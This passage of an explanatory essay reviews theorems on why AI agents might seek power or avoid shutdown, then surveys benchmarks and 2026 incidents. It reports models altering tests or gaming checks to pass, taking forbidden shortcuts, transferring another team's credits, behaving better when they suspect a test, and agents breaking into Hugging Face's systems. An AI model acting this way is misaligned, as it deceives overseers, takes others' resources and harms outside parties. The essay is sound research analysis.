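Training can reverse the tendency too. Suppose developers succeed in training the agent to value A at between 0.9 and 1, while the other values could still be anything. Even if the agent loses nothing by waiting, the hub is better only 14% of the time. If the training goes wrong and leaves A's value between 0 and 0.1, the hub is better more than 99.9% of the time. The agent has the same options in both cases, so we can't work out which case we are in from its options alone.

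### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the first general theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They describe an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards discounted as in the example.

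They define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

power of state s = ((1 − g)/g) × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as g approaches 1. If every state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent can collect only that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. The hub in the example has a power of 3/4.

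In the theorems, a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function you start from, the statement is true for at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states as it is false for. For instance, if the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 rearrangements. The 4 is on A in six of them and behind the hub in the other eighteen.

One of the results holds at any discount rate but requires an exact symmetry. One action must lead to a copy of everything the agent can reach through the other, with the same timing. The hub fails this test because the agent can reach A one step sooner than anything beyond the hub. It would pass if the agent had to take an extra step, such as going through a door, before reaching A.

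Another result doesn't require the symmetry in timing. It assumes instead that the agent doesn't discount future reward and maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. A detour then doesn't lower that average, so agents tend to end up wherever there are more lasting outcomes. Turner and colleagues represent being shut down as a single state that the agent can never leave. Because that state is only one lasting outcome among many, an optimal agent avoids it for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, where a ghost can end the game by catching the player, dodging the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

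AI systems that work toward distant objectives can't discount future outcomes heavily. An AI that valued an outcome 10% less with each month of delay would value a cancer cure five years away at less than 0.2% of a cure today, and would prefer nearly any quick result. The assumption of little or no discounting therefore suits hard objectives fairly well, at least for an AI that looks ahead to the final result itself.

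It is less clear that seeking power in this sense harms anybody. Turner and colleagues note that the same reasoning suggests a robot would avoid immediately breaking a vase in the room, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents that discount future rewards very little would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others.

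Seeking power is not always a good strategy. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which it is a detour for most reward functions. The same is true of the hub when g is 0.5. By their measure, the hub still has more power than a dead end at A, but most goals favour A.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

Trained AI systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a weaker condition than optimality. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. A setting might be the reward function that developers train it on. Suppose every setting that makes the procedure choose the first set can be rearranged in n ways that make it choose the second, and no two of these rearrangements, whether of the same setting or of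 different ones, produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

In the simplest example, Pac-Man has three possible endings: the ghost, a cherry or an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. A player that maximises value survives under four of them, because the ghost is the best ending in only two. The theorem also covers players that don't maximise anything. A player that reads a setting from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only on a 1 survives on five of the six settings. Even a player that picks an ending at random meets the theorem's condition, and it survives two times out of three. The theorem is therefore very general, but "seek" has a weak meaning here, since a player that picks at random isn't trying to survive.

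Turner and Tadepalli then consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects items from a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room, whatever rewards are chosen, so it isn't retargetable in that respect. An algorithm that explores further can learn to fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from another, so making the sword worth more than the key gets it to leave. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. They thought the agents of 2022 were harmless because those agents could not learn sequences of actions long enough to resist being switched off. Agents now complete much longer tasks, so this is a weaker reason to think them harmless.

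The system Christiano described in his reply to Soares is highly retargetable, so the theorem applies to it. But this doesn't refute his point that people could control its target by changing the question. The theorem counts every rearrangement of the settings equally, whereas people choose which questions to ask.

Turner and Tadepalli list three cases in which their results are not worrying or don't apply: the AI shares human interests, nobody can retarget it, or people can retarget only its actions and not the final outcomes it brings about. An AI trained on a reviewer's ratings of each hour's work, as Greenblatt proposed, would be closer to the third case than one trained on results. Turner and Tadepalli think an AI in the third case would be less concerning but also less useful, which matches Greenblatt's worry about performance.

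### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and they try to train agents to behave well. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examined whether the tendency to seek power persists under these conditions. They consider all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal, and call these goals training-compatible. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels that always had a coin at the far end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

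Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. It can collect the shutdown reward only once but can visit some other states repeatedly. Suppose that for n of those states, the repeated visits add up to more than one immediate visit after discounting. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of the n states produces a goal that favours carrying on. The swapped goal is still training-compatible, because none of these states came up in training. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

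The discount rate, g, determines which states count. If the agent reaches a state on its third step and then stays there, its discounted visits add up to g²/(1 − g). The total is 8.1 when g is 0.9, which is enough for the state to count, but only 0.5 when g is 0.5, which is too low.

The proof also requires that rewards are never negative, that the agent learns a goal at all, and that this goal is drawn at random from those compatible with training. The new situation must be one from which the agent can't return to any state it met in training. Together, the last two assumptions mean that training has taught the agent nothing about what to value in the new situation. CoinRun suggests that this is too strong, because the agent there carried a simple goal that had worked before into unfamiliar levels instead of picking up an arbitrary one. The theorem can't be used to predict whether an AI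 that has learned to stop when told to, in thousands of settings, would carry that over to the next one or would carry over "finish the task", if that fitted the training equally well.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) gives a reason to expect the worse result. Suppose a system has a broad goal that people did not intend, and it predicts that supervisors will penalise misbehaviour. It will then behave well, and the high reward it earns will reinforce that goal. When it notices that training has ended, it will seek power more directly. Training would therefore make power-seeking goals more likely than a random choice among the goals compatible with training would. This is an argument about how training works, not a theorem, and it assumes that the system already has such a goal and understands its own situation.

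### Options that power cannot rank

All of these theorems except Benson-Tilsen and Soares's count goals within a particular kind of environment, mostly with rewards that add up over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines what remains true without those assumptions. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent's goals are unknown, and he assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

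In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If that position also widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival fits this pattern because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power fit more loosely because they don't help with every possible goal.

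Real options are seldom so easy to compare, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to one-half, leaving each of the other three with a chance of one-sixth.

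| Agent's goals | Expected value of striking one out | Expected value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants the power to avoid a disaster, and the second wants the power to achieve something rare. Neither position is simply more powerful than the other, so predicting which one an agent would choose requires knowing something about what it wants.

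An AI whose goal is to cure cancer might be more like the second agent, since few of its project's possible outcomes would count as success. It would then value whatever most improves its chance of success, which might be better laboratory equipment rather than money or political influence. This limits the inference from "power is useful" to "the AI will gather resources", even if training doesn't constrain the AI's goal at all.

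The limit matters much less if an agent could get close to what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. Absolute power offers everything any other position does, so we can rank it highest without knowing the agent's goals. An agent that might get near it would be tempted to try unless its other prospects were already very good or it would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and pursuing power is risky, Tarsney thinks convergence may have rather little predictive value. How much we can infer about a future AI from the theorems therefore depends on how much more powerful it is than everyone else.

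One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends so deferential that, when they order a pizza, any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People lose power to an AI when they and the AI want different things and neither will give way.

### From keeping options open to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of arguments for catastrophic risk, separates three increasingly strong claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help with many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The third, which the catastrophic argument needs, is that many intelligent agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently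 disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes the third claim.

The informal defence starts from misalignment, meaning that an AI's goals differ from what people want. Thorstad replies that this premise is too weak, because an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires an AI that places far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or whose other goals can outweigh that concern. Existing examples of unintended goals come mostly from simple systems, he says, and language models understand much more. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether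 it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the request as its author would have wanted, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a difficult project, when nobody had asked it about the ethics of the next step.

Thorstad's criticism of the theorems focuses on Turner and colleagues, who prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown and keep their options open. He points out that resisting shutdown matters mainly once an AI already has a dangerous aim, so it can't be the reason to expect such an aim. Even an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales, would want to be in a good position to achieve it.

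Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to change. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions send the agent there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. He favours the second answer, which undermines the original count, because whether shutdown is one state or a thousand was only a matter of description.

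The example with the hub has the same weakness. If outcome A came in four versions and the agent valued each independently, four outcomes would be available now and three behind the hub. With no discounting, going to the hub would be better only three times in seven. Whether the four versions of A count as four outcomes depends on what the agent cares about, which the count was supposed to leave open.

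Thorstad's last objection is that the number of rearranged goals favouring a behaviour does not measure how likely a real agent is to behave that way. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, the share of rearranged goals that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a trained AI will avoid it. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, saying that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others.

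This objection seems right about what the theorems prove. Thorstad goes further and suggests that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. A standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Tarsney describes as the claim that intelligence has no intrinsic relationship with final goals. The thesis means that moral understanding alone is not enough to make an agent act morally, though it doesn't show that trained systems will have bad goals.

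The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a related conclusion by asking which choices an agent would be likely to make if its desires were picked at random. He found some tendencies, including one toward keeping options open, but according to Tarsney he does not count power-seeking among them. As Thorstad reports the argument, disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. Preferring to have options is also different from preferring to make each option as secure as possible. On Gallow's view, showing that AI systems would seek power in a harmful way requires more specific assumptions about what they want.

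Gallow also objected that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice makes its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney gives the best available reply. His results are simple, but they also imply that agents would accept some risk to gain power, and they cover survival, information and, with some idealisation, resources. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would show power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a fair point about how much evidence justifies concern, though none of his theorems shows that the chance is 50%.

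Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than the taking claim. An AI that broke into another laboratory's computers to finish its analysis of a drug would be taking resources at people's expense without coming close to disempowering humanity. His argument about the bank covers such cases too, since an AI that cared enough about other people's property wouldn't break in. But it would take a smaller flaw in an AI's goals to cause a break-in than to cause a catastrophe.

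### Whether the detour is worth it

In Turner and colleagues' results without discounting, gaining power has no long-run downside for the agent. In reality it takes time and effort, and other people may resist. Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, has argued that for many goals taking over is not worth the trouble. A woman who wants to play the cello could get lessons from the best teachers alive if she ruled a country, but she would make more progress by practising.

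In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith expects power-seeking behaviour by default from systems that plan their actions, understand strategically how the world works, and pursue problematic objectives. In a passage Tarsney quotes, he says such systems will generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal". That qualification leaves room for Grace's point, because other things are not equal when gaining power is slow or dangerous. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that developers could easily train systems not to seek power in unintended ways. Human evolution was not aimed at preventing such behaviour, so human ambition is poor evidence that training can't prevent it.

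A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates how cost enters. An AI can work directly on its objective and succeed with probability p1. Or it can first acquire more resources and then succeed with probability p2, unless somebody stops it, which happens with probability d. If being stopped means failing, the detour pays when

(1 − d) × p2 > p1

If direct work succeeds 90% of the time and the detour would raise this to 99%, the detour is worth taking only if the chance of being stopped is below about 9%. If direct work succeeds 1% of the time and the detour would raise this to 50%, the detour is worth taking even when the AI will probably be stopped, as long as the chance of that is below 98%.

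So the important thing is how difficult the objective is for the system attempting it. Curing a particular cancer might be nearly hopeless for one AI and routine for its successor. A better laboratory could also make the task routine for an AI that had found it nearly hopeless, as Mowshowitz's concession implies. This gives some support to those who expect AIs to use ordinary methods. The first AI able to cure a cancer reliably must have a high chance of success by some route, and if that route is ordinary research, the AI has little to gain from a risky detour.

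But greater ability may also lower d. Suppose an AI improves until direct work succeeds 90% of the time, but the same improvement cuts its chance of being stopped from 50% to 5%. The detour still raises its chance of success, though by much less than before. The gain also doesn't always shrink as the AI improves. An AI can be nearly certain to achieve "cure this patient", but it can always do more to "prevent as many deaths as possible", and an AI with that second objective might find more resources useful at any level of ability.

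The model leaves out whether the detour is legal. Applying for a grant is a detour to acquire resources, but it has a very low d because people rarely stop anyone from asking for money, and it takes nothing from anyone against their will. If asking works nearly as well as stealing, the risk of being caught is a good reason to ask. The calculation favors stealing only when the AI expects to gain much more from it than from asking, and expects to get away with it.

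It also assumes that the AI is willing to consider every means and picks whichever is most likely to succeed. Tarsney points out that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and so might refuse to seek it even when power would serve its other goals. A quantilizer likewise doesn't search for the single best plan. A system that rules out certain means doesn't weigh their chances of success, so a lower d doesn't make it more likely to use them.

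## Controlled tests of what models do when the expected route is hard or closed

A system that will consider any means gains most from leaving the direct route when that route is unlikely to work. Experimenters can test something like this on language-model agents by closing the direct route, making it harder, or leaving it open and raising the stakes, and then counting how often the agent breaks a rule.

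### Tasks that only a violation can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) closed the expected route completely by changing the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description of what the code should do. They told each agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheated.

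Eight models attempted 103 self-contained programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software. Each task came in two versions, one with a single wrong test and one with two tests that contradicted each other. GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, cheated on 76% of the repairs with a wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with a wrong test. Some agents cheated by altering the tests, and others by writing code that passed the tests but departed from the task's description.

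Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a related test with chess in 2025. The models were allowed to win by ordinary play but had almost no chance of doing so, because they faced a much stronger engine. Some of them interfered with the game instead of playing it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length, among those that did this. Unlike Deep Blue, these models could act on more than the board, and some did roughly what Mowshowitz had predicted a general AI would do if told to win at chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess study as a single toy setting, so it is better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they would.

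Impossible tasks show how willing a model is to break a rule when nothing else will work. They can't show that a hard objective requires breaking one, because the experimenters removed every other way to pass. But an agent that keeps failing may be unable to tell whether a task is impossible, in which case it should give up, or just very hard, in which case giving up may be a mistake.

### Closing the route and changing nothing else

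Testing whether the closed route causes the violations requires running the same tasks with the route open. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models and seven workplace tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Every model attempted eight versions of each task three times each, for 1,680 runs in total.

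With the official route open, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs, or 1.9%. When the researchers blocked that route, the number rose to 37 of 210, or 17.6%. Other changes had smaller effects:

| Change | Compared with | Change in how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Block the official route | Route open, shortcut forbidden | +15.7 points |
| Permit the shortcut | Route open, shortcut forbidden | +6.2 points |
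| Make the rule vague | Route open, shortcut forbidden | +4.8 points |
| Call success critical | Route open, shortcut forbidden | 0.0 points |
| Add a threat to survival | Success already called critical | −0.5 points |
| Make the permitted shortcut useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 points |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in about 0.5% if it didn't (last row), which suggests that they were not taking shortcuts at random. The researchers also reviewed the runs and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had already opened a document that set out the relevant rule. This resembles Soares's description of a system that keeps pursuing the same goal after it meets an obstacle.

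Yet in more than four-fifths of the runs with a blocked route, the agents did not take the shortcut, and most left the task unfinished. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in any version, while two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases overall. In one task, the official steps left a budget 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, but GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team. Both faced the same obstacle, so the difference must come from the models. At least for short tasks, these results fit Barnett and Gillen's view that a system that pursues outcomes can still keep constraints on its conduct.

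*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models two simulated tools that would do the same job, and warned them not to use one because of the damage it would cause. The permitted tool returned errors even when the model used it correctly. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy. They combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy or deploy themselves without oversight. Models chose the forbidden tool much more often under high pressure than under none. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 79.0% of the time under pressure.

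This seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, where calling success critical made no difference. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only while the permitted route was open, when an agent had nothing to gain by breaking the rules. Sehwag and colleagues applied pressure while the permitted tool was failing. Both results could be correct if pressure matters mainly once the permitted route fails. Adding high stakes to the blocked version of the *Instrumental Choices* tasks could test this.

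### Making the route harder while leaving it open

Hard objectives such as curing cancer may have a permitted route that is merely long and difficult. Thaman's experiment comes closest to testing this case. He gave 13 models tasks such as searching large logs and training a small predictive model. Each step had a standard version and a hard version. The hard version had more data, misleading files, and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same available shortcuts. Agents that succeeded without shortcuts typically needed 12 tool calls for the standard version and 23 for the hard one.

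All 13 models exploited shortcuts more often on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest solutions become complicated enough compared with the shortcuts. He ran only 40 task instances per model, plus 35 chains of linked tasks, and cautions that the smallest increases mean little individually. Some of his lowest rates are also hard to reconcile with those sample sizes. He reports 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one family of tasks, but a single exploit among the sixty or so scored steps would be more than 1%.

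Part of the rise may come from longer runs rather than greater temptation. If an agent has the same small chance of straying at every tool call, and strays in 11.8% of runs with 12 calls, it will stray in about 21% of runs with 23 calls, slightly more than o3's actual rate. The same calculation for o1 gives a rise from 6.8% to 12.6%, and its actual rate on the hard versions was 12.4%. The calculation works less well for models that seldom cheated. GPT-4o's rate should have risen from 0.9% to 1.7% but reached 4.1%, so difficulty may have made it more prone to shortcuts. This is a rough check because the call counts are typical figures for honest runs only. Under either explanation, agents would stray more often in longer projects.

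*AgentLTL* (2026), a study of whether agents follow procedural rules, also suggests that length matters. Across five levels of difficulty, most models got fewer answers right on harder tasks, but the share of their actions that complied with the rules typically varied by less than 5 percentage points. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did trigger more warnings on harder tasks. Breaking a procedural rule doesn't always bring an agent closer to finishing, which may also help explain why difficulty had so little effect in this study.

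Two other results appear to contradict Thaman's, but the experiments differed in design and in how they counted cheating. Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder tasks and found less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran a similar test with a faulty check on 80 easy and 80 hard programming problems, and also found more exploitation on the easy ones. In these experiments, no honest solution could pass, whatever the problem's original difficulty. The researchers also counted a run as cheating only if the code passed every test, so a cheating solution to a hard problem still had to get the other tests right. Thaman counted any use of a shortcut, whether or not the agent finished the task.

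He also tried closing the shortcuts by restricting the files that agents could read and protecting the checks. The exploitation rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models therefore hardly ever needed the shortcuts. This counts against the idea that success required leaving the expected route, though only for tasks that already had known solutions.

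### How much instructions help

In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of those with contradictory tests under the loosest instructions, but on 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test and not to bend its code to pass. The same change lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. Most of the cheating wasn't explained by the loosest instructions' order to pass all the tests, which conflicted with another order, because both models stayed above 85% when that phrase was removed. On the software repairs, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

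Giving the agent an approved way to stop worked better there. When agents could hand a faulty task to a human, GPT-5's rate on the repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In a small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, when the route was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, a rule stated in the prompt and an approved way to report the problem each lowered this to 4 of 18.

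Explicit prohibitions are less dependable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit available in each of eight settings. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. They fell nearly to zero in a setting where a model short of its sales quota could record invalid sales, but only slightly in the programming settings. The researchers expect weaker effects in real use, because people will not know every exploit in advance. Nobody can specifically forbid a route they did not expect, but the instruction "Stop and tell us if you can't do this as described" covers such routes too.

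According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, earlier studies reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple mathematics tasks, but a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Models can also respond to superficial cues. When Sehwag and colleagues gave a forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, without changing its function or the warnings about it, the rate at which o4-mini chose it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

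Ignorance of the rules does not explain the rest well. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave each of five models 200 written dilemmas and then 120 runs at impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the runs. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measured how often 12 models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints under pressure to meet performance targets. The rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and some models later judged their own conduct unethical. So although GPT-4o gave the right moral reasons when Thorstad asked it about giving people tumours, its answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do during a project.

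### Reward hacking and taking resources

Most of these violations are reward hacking. An agent that gets faulty code through a test gains no money, computing power or influence. Its route is unauthorised but usually not unexpected in the sense used here, because the experimenters knew about the shortcut and were watching for it. The more inventive ways around the tests in *ImpossibleBench* may have been unexpected.

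In three *Instrumental Choices* tasks, the shortcut takes resources: another team's credits, a restricted reserve of funds, or computing time on an account the agent was not assigned. The credits task was one of three tasks that produced 73 of the 86 cases. The other two resource tasks were among the four that produced the remaining 13. GLM-5.1's transfer is a small, clear instance of taking resources at someone else's expense, but the model took only the 500 credits its task lacked. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument also predicts that systems will build up reserves that might be useful later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results do not by themselves confirm instrumental convergence.

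*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify its test as narrow and moderately realistic, and say it measures a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured how often OLMo-3, an openly released model, expressed behaviour such as self-preservation, acquiring resources or resisting oversight at successive stages of training. The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% near the 200th step, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version of OLMo-3, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% during reinforcement learning.

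Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested the larger OLMo-3 before and after its later training, and found that reward hacking rose by about a third. If both results hold up, much the same training made the same model more likely to exploit its tasks and less likely to express power-seeking goals. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a high rate of reward hacking as evidence that a model will seek resources.

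### What counts as reliable success

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated at a higher rate than METR had detected in any public model run in the same way. Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

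Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but removed so much data that the plausible range was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, it thought Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also noted that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can change how much a model cheats.

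The 270-hour figure reflects the tasks Sol could get marked as complete, whether or not it cheated. The 11.3-hour figure reflects only those it completed within the rules, so it depends on how often Sol broke them. Neither figure shows what Sol could do if it always kept to the rules, because a run that ended in cheating might otherwise have succeeded honestly. Thaman's experiment with closed shortcuts shows that this is a real possibility.

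How a test scores cheating could determine whether systems that reliably achieve hard objectives appear to leave the permitted route. If cheating counts as success, a system can raise its measured reliability by cheating more. If it counts as failure, only a system that mostly keeps to permitted routes can qualify as reliable, so reliable systems stay on those routes almost by definition. A fair test has to record whether the outcome came about and, separately, how the system brought it about. Thaman recorded both, as did Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

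Even then, many cheats don't bring about the outcome. An agent that finds out what a hidden test expects and supplies only that hasn't produced the working program it was asked for, whereas moving another team's credits can keep a cloud service running. When the objective is to cure cancer, "reliably" should refer to the outcome, because a falsified trial result doesn't cure patients. On that reading, the 270-hour figure is weak evidence of whether Sol could reach a hard objective by unauthorised means, because much of what it counts may be success at satisfying a checker.

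### Whether more capable models deviate more

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In *PropensityBench*, general capability had little connection with how often a model chose the forbidden tool. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let six models reason for longer, all six exploited their tasks somewhat more, though for three the increase was within the margin of error.

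How often a model exploits its tasks seems to depend more on how developers trained it than on how capable it is. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and exploitation rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same initial training, completed 77.8% and 81.2% of their tasks, but their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 also had similar success rates, 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus used no shortcuts on the standard versions of the tasks, while o3 used them in 11.8% of cases. So models did not need to exploit tasks often to succeed often at this level of difficulty.

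Evidence about the newest models conflicts. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's previous models. Yet OpenAI had presented Astra as far better behaved than Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, independent findings undercut that portrayal. A model can improve in the situations its developers test and get worse in others.

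Low rates are also becoming harder to interpret, because a capable model may recognise an artificial scenario and behave better in it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built their tasks to look like ordinary work, and found only 11 of 1,680 runs in which a model clearly remarked that it might be in a test, though they could not detect unexpressed suspicions. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

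## Incidents in which AI agents left their assigned route

In the controlled tests, researchers chose the shortcuts in advance and watched for agents to take them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each found that agents being tested had taken routes nobody had planned and had acted on the systems of real people and organisations. Four questions help compare the cases: what the objective was, whether an expected route was open, what the agents sought, and whether they gained lasting resources or only a better score.

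### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a piece of software with a particular weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked.

Many of the agents had no expected route to their flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

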